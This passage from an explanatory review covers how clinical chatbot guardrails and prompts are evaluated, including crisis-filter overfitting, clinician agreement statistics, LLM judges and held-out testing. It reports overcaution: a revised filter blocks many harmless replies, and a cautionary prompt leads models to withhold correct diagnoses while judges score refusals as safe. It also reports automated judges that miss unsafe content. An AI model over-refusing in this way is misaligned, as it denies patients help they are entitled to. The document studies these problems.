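Lyu and colleagues used a theorem prover to confirm several properties of the rules, including the exception for disordered eating, and also checked all 393,216 valid combinations of facts. These checks could not have prevented the extra blocks, because the rules worked as designed on the facts they received. Lyu and Rahmani similarly note that anyone can recompute their system's verdicts from the stored facts, but the facts may be wrong. No one has tested whether these records help an independent auditor find errors, and the people who traced this fault had built the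 filter and knew where to look.

### Was this overfitting?

The team revised a guardrail in response to a small set of messages. Its agreement with the clinicians on those messages rose from 38 to 61 out of 94, but it then did worse on new prompts, which at first looks like overfitting.

However, the first result compares one part of the filter with clinicians' labels, while the second counts blocked replies, whether or not the blocks were justified. To show overfitting, the team would need to use the same measure on both sets.

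The two sets also contain different kinds of messages. The labelled messages are about people's mental health, whereas the held-out prompts come from a collection built to make models refuse and cover seven categories, including chemical weapons, drug abuse and medical privacy. A rise in blocking on such prompts doesn't show how much more often users of a mental-health chatbot would be blocked. They could even be blocked less often, since the crisis signal produced far fewer false alarms on the labelled messages.

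Distribution shift is therefore a better description of what happened. The new wording and the uncertainty policy worked tolerably well on messages that revealed something about the writer's state of mind, but badly on prompts that revealed nothing about it. The revision may also have been overfitted to the 94 messages, but the results on the 500 prompts can't show whether it was.

### A test on similar messages

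The evidence does not include a comparison of the old and new versions on unused messages of the same kind as the 94. Such a test could use the 2,252 messages that *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026) collected from 12 public datasets. Lyu and colleagues' sample of 294 came from this collection, so well over 1,500 are unused. A language model assigned most of the existing labels, so clinicians would have to label the test messages.

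If specificity rose from about 28% to about 60% on these messages too, the revision's main benefit would have generalized. If it rose only to 35%, most of the improvement would have been specific to the 94 messages. With the same mix as before, 240 new messages would include about 194 that aren't relevant to the crisis check, enough to estimate specificity to within 7 points. Estimating sensitivity to within 5 points would take more labelling, roughly 1,100 messages in total, because it requires over 200 relevant ones.

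The test should also count blocked replies. The revised filter blocked 22 of 50 replies to messages that a rough sorting method had classed as plainly harmless, which suggests that over-refusal isn't limited to strange prompts about skin images. But that count covers only the revised version, so it doesn't show whether the revision increased or reduced over-refusal.

Even a test on similar messages can be hard to interpret. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a prompted crisis detector on 1,800 simulated messages created for the project, and then on 794 messages from an outside dataset. Sensitivity hardly changed (99.0% and 98.2%), but specificity fell from 99.2% to 85.9%. The specificity of OpenAI's general moderation filter, which nobody had adapted to the project's messages, also fell, from 99.9% to 89.9%. The outside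 messages were therefore probably harder, which may account for much of the detector's fall, though overfitting to the project's messages could also have contributed. Running the old and new versions of a filter on the same fresh messages avoids this problem, because any difficulty in the messages affects both.

The proportion of messages that are crises also matters. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* describes a crisis detector developed on patients' messages to a mental-health service. About a third of those messages were true crises. The researchers then tested the detector on a month of new messages from the service, in which only 557 of 102,471, or about 0.5%, were crises.

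At that rate, and if Lyu and colleagues' percentages held, the revised guardrail would raise about 3,300 fewer false alarms per 10,000 messages and miss about six more crises. Clinicians would have to judge whether that is a good exchange, and they would need better estimates than 18 relevant messages can provide.

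## Would other clinicians have asked for the same changes?

Lyu and colleagues counted 18 of the 94 messages as relevant to the crisis check, using the more experienced clinician's label wherever their two clinicians disagreed. The other clinician labeled 26 as relevant. A team that listened only to that clinician might have been slower to narrow the definition of a crisis.

The same doubt applies to any correction from one or two reviewers. The new instruction probably reflects shared medical knowledge if most clinicians would have made the same objection, but if few would have, the team has written one person's preference into the prompt. Researchers rarely ask several clinicians to suggest edits independently, so most of the evidence is about *inter-rater reliability*, which is how consistently different reviewers rate the same output.

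### Measuring agreement

Raw percentages can make agreement look better than it is. Suppose two clinicians each mark 10% of messages as crises but pick them at random. They will still agree on about 82% of messages, because both leave most of them unmarked. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the two reviewers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each reviewer uses each label. Kappa is 1 when the reviewers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance.

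In the mental-health project, the two clinicians agreed about the crisis-resource check on 15 of the 19 pilot messages (79%). They would have agreed on about 57% by chance, so kappa was 0.513, roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Over all 94 messages, they agreed on 80 (85%), and kappa was 0.589. They agreed more about what kind of problem a message described (kappa 0.793) and less about its exact severity (kappa 0.512), although their severity ratings were within one level for 89 of the 94 messages.

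For scores on a scale, researchers usually use the *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the outputs:

ICC = V_outputs / (V_outputs + V_reviewers + V_rest).

V_reviewers is the variation due to some reviewers scoring more harshly than others across all outputs. V_rest is all other variation, such as from two reviewers preferring different answers or one reviewer losing concentration. If the ICC is 0.1, only a tenth of the variation comes from the outputs, and one reviewer's score is a poor guide to how another would score the same output.

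### How many reviewers would it take?

In the diabetes chatbot's evaluation, the ICC for a single clinician's rating of accuracy was 0.087, so clinicians' shared view of the answers accounted for less than 10% of the variation in accuracy scores. Agreement was higher on empathy and actionability (0.324 for each), even though accuracy sounds more objective.

Averaging several clinicians' ratings helps because their individual quirks partly cancel out. If *r* is the reliability of one rating, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* ratings:

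R_k = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

For accuracy and three raters, this is 0.261/1.174, or about 0.22, which matches the figure Guo and colleagues published. The first two columns of figures below are theirs. The last applies the same formula to their single-rater figures to find how many raters would bring the reliability of the average rating to 0.8.

| Quality | One rater | Average of three | Raters needed for 0.8 |
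|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy | 0.087 | 0.223 | 42 |
| Guideline adherence | 0.102 | 0.254 | 36 |
| Clarity | 0.214 | 0.449 | 15 |
| Personalisation | 0.219 | 0.457 | 15 |
| Actionability | 0.324 | 0.590 | 9 |
| Empathy | 0.324 | 0.590 | 9 |
| **Overall** | **0.272** | **0.529** | **11** |

The figure of 42 raters is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the single-rater reliability of accuracy runs from 0.007 to 0.159, which corresponds to a range from 22 raters to more than 500. But even 22 diabetologists is more than any hospital would convene to review a prompt.

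The chatbot's lead over the clinicians holds despite these low figures, because it is an average over hundreds of ratings. The figures matter more during prompt development, when a team may change an instruction because one clinician disliked one answer. The team's position is probably worse than the table suggests. Guo and colleagues calculated these coefficients from the chatbot's and the clinicians' answers together, so part of the agreement comes from the chatbot's answers being better. For the chatbot's answers alone, which are all that clinicians see when they review drafts, the single-rater figure for overall quality was 0.154, and ratings would have to be averaged over 22 raters to reach 0.8.

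### What a low coefficient can hide

ICC can be low even when clinicians disagree only slightly. If almost every answer deserves a 4 or a 5, the answers differ so little that small disagreements between clinicians account for most of the variation in scores. Kappa has a similar problem. In *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, reviewers gave identical scores to 98.2% of 110 answers on two clinical scales, but kappa was only 0.491 because nearly all the scores were the same.

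Bunched scores probably lowered the diabetes agreement figures, since at least half of the chatbot's accuracy scores were 4 or 5. But bunching can't fully explain the low agreement, because scores for the clinicians' own answers were more spread out, and the single-rater ICC for the overall quality of those answers was still only 0.045.

Rating an answer is also different from proposing an edit. Two clinicians might both give an answer 3 out of 5, one because it is too long and the other because it leaves out a warning. Or they might give it a 3 and a 5 but want the same sentence added. The diabetes coefficients therefore don't show whether clinicians would have asked for the same edits.

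Agreement can be much better than this. In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, five raters scored 252 chatbot answers about diabetic kidney disease. The ICC for accuracy was 0.647 for one rater and 0.902 for the average of all five, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether models' answers were correct, and pairs of them agreed 84% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.61. Both studies used answers from several models, which may have differed more in quality than one chatbot's answers do, so a team has to measure its own reviewers' reliability rather than use a figure from another study.

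### Mistakes and missing information

Some disagreement is error, as when a reviewer misreads a dose, skips a line or grades more harshly at the end of a long day. Such errors differ from person to person, so averaging removes much of their effect, and a second look often removes the rest. These errors can be common. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists who reread breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, agreed with their own earlier reading only 53% of the time.

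Reviewers also have to guess at facts they haven't been given, and they guess differently. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether a model's answer met a written criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases overall. They disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the question was ambiguous or left out important information, 13.4% when the question was clear but the medicine itself was uncertain, and 13.2% when nothing was uncertain.

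This suggests a simple improvement for teams like the one in Ohio, whose clinicians reviewed drafts without the patient's chart. Giving reviewers more context would probably remove some disagreements that look like differences of opinion, but it wouldn't remove most of them, since missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

### Different thresholds for caution

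Careful clinicians with all the facts can still disagree about what is acceptable. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists with different subspecialties and approaches rate the same 360 chatbot replies about mental health. The psychiatrists first practised with the scales together for 90 minutes, but their agreement was still low, with single-rater ICCs ranging from 0.087 to 0.295.

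The lowest figure was for boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply conveyed the chatbot's limits. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2 out of 5, including 163 of the 170 that another psychiatrist rated 4. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said a reply earned a high mark only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

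These ratings would have led to different prompts. The strict psychiatrist would have asked for a reminder in nearly every reply, and the lenient one would have seen no need for one. An engineer couldn't tell from their average score, about 3, whether to add the reminder. Recruiting 40 more psychiatrists would give a precise estimate of the average psychiatrist's standard, but someone would still have to decide whether that standard is right for the chatbot's users.

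The psychiatrists also disagreed more where mistakes could do most harm. On average, their ratings deviated by about 0.6 points for replies about hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for those about ADHD. With only three psychiatrists, Jafari and colleagues can't show how common each standard is, or whether it comes from a person's training or temperament.

Borgohain and Mariathas found much less of this, with consistent differences in leniency between physicians accounting for only 2.4% of the variation in judgments. Their physicians answered narrow yes-or-no questions, which may leave less room for personal standards than a five-point scale for "boundaries". If so, a team could get more consistent feedback by asking "Does this reply need a phone number?" instead of "Is this reply safe?"

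A similar split appeared in a real review loop. He et al. had three family physicians rate the same questions for patients after each of two prompt revisions. Two of the physicians judged 97% to 100% of the questions clinically valid, while the third judged 71% valid in one round and 74% in the next. If either of the first two had been the only reviewer, the team would have found almost nothing left to fix, even though the third saw problems with more than a quarter of the questions. The team concluded that they needed clearer guidelines for reviewers and perhaps a larger panel.

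### Different local rules and specialties

Some disagreements have a correct answer that depends on where the patient lives. NHS eligibility for GLP-1 drugs is one example, and Guo and colleagues suggest that clinicians trained in different health systems may judge answers about it differently. In these cases, someone should look up the rule rather than average the ratings, because if only one rater in six knows the current rule, the other five will outvote that person.

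Medical guidelines can differ between countries even when doctors read the same research. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) gives the example of osteoporosis. American guidelines combine bone density with a risk calculator that uses about ten variables, while guidelines in German-speaking countries use a tool with about fifty.

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much local rules matter. It adapted 79 health consultations and their physician-written marking criteria for Japan, replacing foreign emergency numbers, drugs and guidelines, among other changes. An automated grader then marked identical answers under the adapted criteria and under a plain translation. The verdict changed on 17.7% of the modified criteria, compared with 7.3% when the grading was repeated. So on roughly one modified criterion in ten, an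 answer's mark depended on which version the grader used. Some of the modifications were repairs or changes of wording, so local medicine doesn't account for all of the difference.

Ratings can also differ by specialty within one country. In *When AI speaks like a specialist*, experts in inflammatory bowel disease gave a set of human and ChatGPT answers an average of 4.32 out of 5, while other clinicians gave them 3.95. If the pass mark had been 4, the set would have passed with the experts and failed with the other clinicians.

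*Assessing ChatGPT's Educational Potential in Lung Cancer Radiotherapy* comes closest to providing independent requests for edits. In it, six clinicians from three specialties rated the same eight answers. A thoracic surgeon wanted the chances of success and recurrence, a medical oncologist wanted a mention of the meetings where specialists plan treatment together, and a radiation oncologist wanted the types of radiotherapy distinguished. The requests were compatible, but each specialist noticed a different omission, so a prompt written with only one of them would probably have left the other two gaps. Satisfying all three would make the answers longer, which patients might not like.

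### One lead reviewer or a panel?

Even with this much disagreement, there are good reasons to let one clinician decide what goes into a prompt. Instructions in a prompt affect each other, so a set written by one person is less likely to contain contradictions. Hisada and colleagues chose a single specialist to edit each consultation's criteria partly for this reason. Each consultation had about 13 interdependent criteria, and they expected pooling several physicians' versions to be expensive and to risk inconsistency.

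A lead reviewer can also settle a question quickly and take responsibility for the answer. Anyone who disagrees with the self-injury rule in the mental-health project can read exactly what one clinician decided, and Lyu and colleagues could measure the effects of that decision. No single person is responsible for an average of several opinions, and Jafari and colleagues object that averaging can produce a standard that no clinician holds.

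When only one clinician reviews outputs, every rule looks equally settled. Lyu and colleagues resolved 52 of their 94 items by deferring to the more experienced of two clinicians, as both had agreed beforehand. The clinicians had disagreed about which checks were relevant in 38 of those items and about severity in 34. With only one clinician, nobody would have known that these labels were open to dispute. The disagreements also helped to refine the rules. In the pilot, all those about the crisis check came from two gaps in its definition, which the more experienced clinician then closed.

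Lyu and colleagues also recalculated their results using the overruled labels, a check that a team with a single reviewer can't run. None of their conclusions changed direction, but one error rate fell from 15.4% to 5.6%.

Even a small panel can reveal that clinicians disagree about a rule. Suppose 30% of clinicians would reject a proposed instruction and 70% would accept it. A single reviewer can't reveal that split. If the team picks reviewers at random and they judge independently, the chance that both views appear is 1 − 0.7^k − 0.3^k for k reviewers, which is 42% for two, 63% for three and 83% for five. Three clinicians would expose most disputes of this kind, though they are far too few for a reliable accuracy score in the diabetes study.

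A team can have both a lead reviewer and a panel, provided that the panel members give their views separately before the lead decides. Hisada and colleagues used the opposite order. After the specialist had edited the criteria, two other physicians reviewed them without knowing who or what had written each one, and both approved 93.6% without changes. But when the reviewers used the criteria to mark a model's answers, they agreed on only 75.6% of the judgments, with a kappa of 0.51. Reviewers can easily approve a sensible-looking rule and then apply it differently. Asking them to apply a proposed guardrail separately to a few outputs is therefore a better test of whether they agree on it than asking if they approve of the wording.

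More discussion won't necessarily settle the remaining disputes, and Jafari and colleagues warn that it may produce conformity instead of better judgment. They recommend that developers report how much their experts agreed and whose approach the system follows. They also suggest more cautious behaviour or human review for the topics on which experts disagree most. For a prompt, the lead could record each contested instruction with the reason for it and the objections to it, so that a hospital with different patients knows which instructions to reconsider.

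Even a unanimous panel of clinicians can misjudge what patients want. He et al. showed patients 30 of the model's questions, chosen largely because the physicians had rated them highly. For 11 of the 30, the patients' average rating for usefulness was below 3.5 out of 5.

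## Can an automated judge check the outputs clinicians have no time to read?

A panel of clinicians might read a few hundred outputs from a system that will produce thousands every week, so many teams have a second language model grade the rest. This *LLM judge* receives the patient's question, the system's output and grading instructions, and returns a score or a verdict such as "unsafe".

Clinicians label a sample of perhaps a hundred outputs. The team compares the judge's verdicts with those labels, rewrites the marking instructions if the two differ too often, and then runs the judge on the remaining outputs.

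Automated judges can work well for narrow tasks. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used them for tasks such as extracting the final diagnosis from a model's answer. An experienced clinician checked the judges. At least 95% of each judge's findings were correct (precision), and each judge made at least 96% of the findings it should have made (recall).

Deciding whether an answer is medically sound is harder. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 49 studies. Agreement between judges and experts ranged from 0.82 to 0.93 on structured documentation tasks but from 0.47 to 0.71 on complex reasoning, where 1 is perfect agreement. The lower figures aren't entirely due to judge error, since on complex tasks physicians agreed with judges about as well as they agreed with each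 other. But 13 of the 49 studies used no human experts to check the judge, and the other 36 used a median of three. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), which covers 134 studies, also found that reliability varied with the task, and concluded that judges should complement experts rather than replace them.

### How overfitting comes back

In the invented example above, a chatbot approved ibuprofen for a patient on warfarin. Suppose the team adds the clinicians' objection to both the chatbot's prompt and the judge's instructions. The chatbot now follows the rule, and the judge confirms this on 20,000 outputs. But neither set of instructions mentions apixaban or naproxen, so the judge may miss the same mistake with those drugs every time.

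The judge's model might detect the danger from its own training. This is less likely if it belongs to the same family as the chatbot's model, because both may lack the same knowledge. Li, Akhtar and colleagues recommend using a different family, but 27 of their 49 studies used only GPT models as judges.

If the team tunes the judge until it matches the clinicians' labels, its agreement with those labels measures the judge's performance only on outputs they have already reviewed. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), which isn't about medicine, the researchers took a simple precaution by labelling 540 outputs for tuning the judge's prompt and another 108 for testing it.

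The choice of few-shot examples can also distort a judge. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested this on questions about videos, changing only the balance of "yes" and "no" verdicts among the judge's examples. When the examples leaned towards "yes", the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 percentage points above the human consensus on one dataset and 19.5 points on another. Examples that leaned towards "no" had no comparable effect. Most drafts are acceptable by the last round of a clinical review, so a team that takes its examples from that round could easily create a lenient judge. Because of criteria drift, early labels may also reflect standards that the clinicians have since abandoned.

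Clinicians' examples may also make a judge stricter without making it better at telling complete answers from incomplete ones. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on finding answers to patients that left out important information. It measured how well they separated the two by the *AUC*, the probability that a judge ranks a random complete answer above a random incomplete one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With one rubric, adding ten labelled examples and more detailed instructions raised the share of incomplete answers that Llama 3.3 caught from 27% to 68%. Its AUC barely changed, from 0.65 to 0.64, because it also flagged many more complete answers.

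Examples did help one combination of model and rubric, which improved from 0.53 to 0.63. But no judge in the main comparison scored above 0.66, and the best score on the dataset that clinicians had labelled directly was 0.56. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers.

Even when a judge and a clinician both marked an answer incomplete, their explanations of what was missing fully agreed only 24.6% of the time, as assessed by another model. In one case about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about dropping a weight on the abdomen, while the judge's explanation mentioned conditions such as pre-eclampsia. A team that edited its prompt to fix what the judge flagged would have left the clinician's concern unaddressed.

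### One cautionary prompt, two judges

The choice of judge can also change how large an improvement appears. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, Afrasyab (2026) tested an edit that a cautious clinician might well request. The standard prompt instructed the model to answer as accurately and safely as possible. The cautionary prompt instructed it to list the evidence it had and lacked, decide whether this was sufficient, and avoid a definitive diagnosis or treatment if it wasn't.

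Four models each answered the same 300 case variants under the standard prompt and the cautionary prompt, which gave 1,200 pairs of answers. The cases came from three public collections, and many had relevant details removed. The main judge, GPT-5.4-nano, checked for *unsafe overconfidence*, meaning a definite diagnosis or plan without enough information to support it. It flagged 592 answers (49.3%) under the standard prompt and 296 (24.7%) under the cautionary one. In 348 pairs it flagged only the standard-prompt answer, and in 52 it flagged only the cautionary-prompt answer.

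A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, graded the same answers by the same criteria, and its grades showed a fall of only 13.1 points. The two judges agreed on 67% of the 3,534 answers they both graded, which included some from additional tests. The main judge rated 1,147 answers unsafe that Sonnet rated safe, and the reverse happened only 15 times.

The safety score also did not penalize unnecessary refusals, because a model that declines to answer counts as safe even if it had all the information it needed. Afrasyab therefore examined 330 pairs of answers to cases with complete information and a known diagnosis. Correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3%, and the share of answers that withheld a diagnosis rose from 12.7% to 46.4%. The table shows how much the models differed.

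| Model | Flagged as unsafe, standard prompt | Flagged as unsafe, cautionary prompt | Change in correct diagnoses (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 27.0% | −2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3% | 15.3% | −7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0% | 5.7% | −10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.7% | 50.7% | −58 |

Gemini's correct diagnoses fell from 75% to 17%, but a team that looked only at the main judge's safety score would have seen a 30-point improvement. The overall 30-point loss in correct diagnoses depends heavily on Gemini, which must have supplied over 40% of the 330 pairs to produce an average that high. Weighting the four models equally gives a loss of about 19 points. A third judge graded the diagnoses, and no clinician has checked its grades.

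The cautionary prompt did change the models' behaviour, though. To check whether the judge was simply rewarding the headings that the prompt produced, such as "evidence missing", Afrasyab kept the headings but told the models to commit to an answer. The main judge flagged 79.8% of those answers, compared with 22.9% for the cautionary prompt on the same cases. Two paraphrases of the cautionary prompt worked about as well as the original, so the effect didn't depend on its exact wording.

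### Which judge was right?

As with the crisis filter, a judge's sensitivity is the share of unsafe outputs it flags, and its specificity is the share of safe outputs it passes, based on clinicians' labels. Three physicians rated answers for Afrasyab without knowing the model, the prompt or either judge's verdict.

In the first set of 120 answers, the main judge flagged 44% as unsafe, while a majority of physicians called only 6.7% unsafe. The second set of 90 included many answers that the main judge had flagged and Sonnet had passed. The physicians could rate 46 of these, and they agreed with Sonnet on all of them.

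That result comes from two physicians, because Afrasyab excluded the third physician's ratings of the second set. The third physician marked 87.8% of the answers in that set unsafe, compared with 5.8% in the first, and gave almost identical reasons for 79 of the 90. The exclusion seems reasonable, and it probably made no difference, since the other two would have outvoted the third. A bigger concern is that 21 of the 90 answers were cut off or otherwise impossible to rate, and a disproportionate share of these were answers that both judges had rated unsafe.

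The main judge may have been so strict partly because the paper defines unsafe overconfidence in two ways. One version covers only answers that neither state their uncertainty nor ask for missing information, while in the other, either failure seems to be enough. The judge also flagged 64% of the standard-prompt answers to cases with complete information, where a definite diagnosis should usually be acceptable.

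### Six unsafe answers

The first two sets were poorly suited to measuring sensitivity because they contained few unsafe answers and the judges' verdicts had influenced which answers the physicians saw.

If a judge's flags influence which outputs clinicians read, its sensitivity can seem higher than it is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are unsafe, and the judge flags 50 of them along with 50 safe ones. Its sensitivity is 50%. If clinicians read only the flagged outputs, every unsafe output they find is one the judge caught, so its sensitivity will seem to be 100%. If they read 50 flagged and 50 unflagged outputs, they will find about 25 unsafe ones in the first group and three in the second, so its sensitivity will seem to be about 90%.

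For a third set, Afrasyab chose 72 answers using only the prompt and the kind of information missing from the case. Including some answers from the prompt that told models to commit to an answer made the set more likely to contain unsafe answers, without favouring those the judge had caught. The physicians could rate 66 of the 72, and a majority called six unsafe. The main judge had flagged all six (100% sensitivity), but also 27 of the 60 safe answers (55% specificity).

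Six unsafe answers are too few to establish the judge's sensitivity. The 95% confidence interval runs from 61% to 100%, and a judge that misses a quarter of unsafe answers would still catch six in a row 18% of the time. Showing that sensitivity is at least 95% would require the judge to catch 59 unsafe answers without a miss. At the rate of unsafe answers in this set, physicians would have to rate about 650 answers to find 59.

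Of the eight answers that at least one physician called unsafe, seven came from the prompt that demanded a definite answer and none came from the cautionary prompt. The judge's sensitivity is therefore unknown for the cautionary prompt, the one a hospital might use.

### Correcting a judge's figures

If a team knows a judge's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp), it can estimate the true share of unsafe outputs, u, from the share the judge flags, f. The judge flags some unsafe outputs correctly and some safe ones by mistake, so

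f = u × Se + (1 − u) × (1 − Sp), which gives u = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with sensitivity and specificity estimated from human labels. For the main judge, with a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.55, the correction gives an unsafe rate of about 8% for the standard prompt and −37% for the cautionary one.

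A negative rate is impossible, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong. With a specificity of 55%, the judge would flag 45% of answers even if all of them were safe, but it flagged only 24.7% under the cautionary prompt. Its specificity on those answers must have been at least 75%. Some of the apparent safety gain may come from fewer false alarms about cautious-sounding answers rather than fewer unsafe answers.

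Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a comparison between two models can be reversed when the judge grades one less accurately than the other. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind because the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers. Correcting both models' scores with the same sensitivity and specificity widened the false gap to 33 points. A method that used human labels for each model's answers put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 4.8.

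The same could happen with two versions of a prompt, so clinicians need to label outputs from both, and a handful of labels isn't enough. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which tested film and product recommendations, one correction relied on a specificity estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

### Errors in opposite directions

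A strict judge can flag an output for lacking something it contains. Lyu and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 the full text of their mental-health rules and had it grade replies directly. Of the 65 replies that contained 988 or 911, it flagged 55 for lacking a crisis resource. When the researchers asked the same model, as a separate factual question, whether each reply contained a recognised resource, its output was yes for 54 of those 55, so it could find the number but had misapplied the rule.

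Letting the judge explain its reasoning hardly helped, since it still flagged 54 such replies. It also gave identical verdicts in three repeated runs, so consistent verdicts can still be wrong. In a separate check of 20 replies flagged for encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, 19 did not break the rule. However, the judge raised false crisis alarms on 28.4% of replies that needed no flag, compared with 48.1% for the team's own filter.

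Other automated judges are too lenient. In *CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025), 100 mental-health professionals rated answers to questions from a public counselling forum, and nine language models rated the same answers on the same criteria. The models mostly gave higher marks than the professionals. All nine gave the lowest possible toxicity scores, even where professionals had found harmful or inappropriate content. When asked to pick out problem sentences, most models missed every toxic or incorrect one that at least two professionals had marked.

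In a second test, professionals wrote 120 questions designed to provoke particular failures, such as recommending a specific medicine. The judges had a definition and an example of each failure, but the best judge scored only 0.50 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The most recent model tested was GPT-5, so newer judges may do better.

Li, Yao and colleagues also report that every judge rated Gemini's answers above GPT-4's, while the professionals preferred GPT-4. This is weaker evidence against the judges than it sounds, because the professionals' averages were almost tied, at 3.26 and 3.28 out of 5. The judges' inflated scores are a more serious problem. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2026) also found inflation when it compared four judges with experts across 70,000 ratings. Those judges showed good reliability on guidance and informativeness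 but some unreliability on safety.

The marking instructions may explain part of the difference. The strict judges checked for specific faults, while the lenient ones in the first CounselBench test mostly rated quality on a scale. In the study by DeLucia and colleagues, judges generally flagged more answers after the instructions told them to search for omissions. An overly strict judge may lead the team to make edits that cause over-refusal, while a lenient one may lead it to stop revising the prompt too early.

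### How to use the grades

A judge is most useful for comparing versions. Afrasyab's two judges both found an improvement, though they differed on its size. In *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), three judges from different companies ranked 20 models almost identically on mental-health conversations. But judges can share a bias, and Fiedler's example shows that a ranking can be wrong. Clinicians should therefore confirm any comparison that will decide which version patients use.

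A judge can also select answers for clinicians to review. In Afrasyab's third set, physicians who read only the 33 flagged answers would have found all six unsafe ones with half the reading. Judges probably do better with specific questions, as human reviewers seem to. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a judge agreed with trained annotators on 95.4% of 3,864 narrow marking items, although all the answers came from one model.

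Without fresh clinician labels, however, a judge's grades can't show how many unsafe outputs it passed. If clinicians read a random 300 of 5,000 outputs that the judge passed and find nothing unsafe, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 50 unsafe outputs among the 5,000. If the team then edits the prompt, that limit no longer applies, because the 300 labels are for outputs from the old prompt and the judge may make different mistakes on the new ones.

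## How can development and testing be kept apart?

Every edit puts the earlier labels out of date, so a team has to stop editing at some point and test the finished version on cases it did not use while editing.

In *Improving reliability and accuracy of structured data extraction*, Poser, Klimas and colleagues (2026) developed and tested a prompt on the same 30 reports, written by neurologists about patients with multiple sclerosis. Language models used the prompt to extract 18 facts from each report, such as current drug and walking distance. Over nine rounds of revision, the average error rate fell from about 15% to 11%, and a majority vote of three models lowered it to 6.7%.

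Some of this improvement would probably carry over to new reports. For example, an instruction to give a drug's active substance should help with any report. But the team also added wording for odd cases found in these reports. Poser and colleagues warn that this can cause overfitting, and that the prompt would need significant changes at another clinic, if it could be transferred at all. Without testing the prompt on new reports, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from each kind of edit.

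Some answers got worse even on the reports the team had read. With OpenAI's o3-mini, errors about current and past immunotherapy fell from 24 to 8, but errors about other medicines rose from 5 to 11 and errors about walking distance rose from 0 to 6. The model's settings allowed some randomness, so a few of these changes may be due to chance.

### Nine untouched cases at Imperial

In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026) held some cases back from development. Resident physicians at Imperial College Healthcare, a group of five London hospitals, chose 52 patients they had treated. The team divided the patients into five groups with similar average lengths of stay and locked one group of nine away before development began on the other 43. GPT-4 drafted two sections of each discharge summary. The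 main question four residents answered about each draft was whether they would be willing to sign their name to it.

| Answer | First round (43 development cases) | Second round (39 development cases) | Final test (9 new cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 47% (33–61%) | 18% (9–33%) | 11% (2–43%) |
| Yes, with minor changes | Not offered | 28% (17–44%) | 56% (27–81%) |
| Yes | 53% (39–67%) | 54% (39–68%) | 33% (12–65%) |

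The figures in brackets are 95% intervals. Judged by refusals alone, the prompt improved between rounds and did even better on new patients. But the share of summaries a physician would sign without changes barely moved between rounds and was lower in the final test.

The results differ mainly because the team changed the answer scale. In the first round, a physician who wanted a small correction had to choose between yes and no. The second round added "yes, with minor changes", which physicians chose for 11 of the 39 summaries. If they had refused all 11 under the old scale, the refusal rate would have been 46% (18 of 39), almost the same as in the first round. If they had signed all 11, the rate would still have fallen to 18%. The share of summaries rated clear rose from 44% to about 80%, which suggests that the edits did help.

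Carenzo and colleagues sensibly added the new answer because a real tool would let physicians make small edits. They could have kept the two rounds comparable by asking the physicians to regrade some first-round summaries on the new scale.

The final test is too small to show whether the prompt did better or worse on new patients. Three unqualified approvals out of nine are compatible with a true rate from 12% to 65%, which includes the second round's 54%. The prompt had also changed since that round, and physicians rated the third version only on the nine new cases, so it has no development score to compare with. The team could have checked for overfitting by also running the final prompt on nine development cases and mixing those summaries in with the test summaries.

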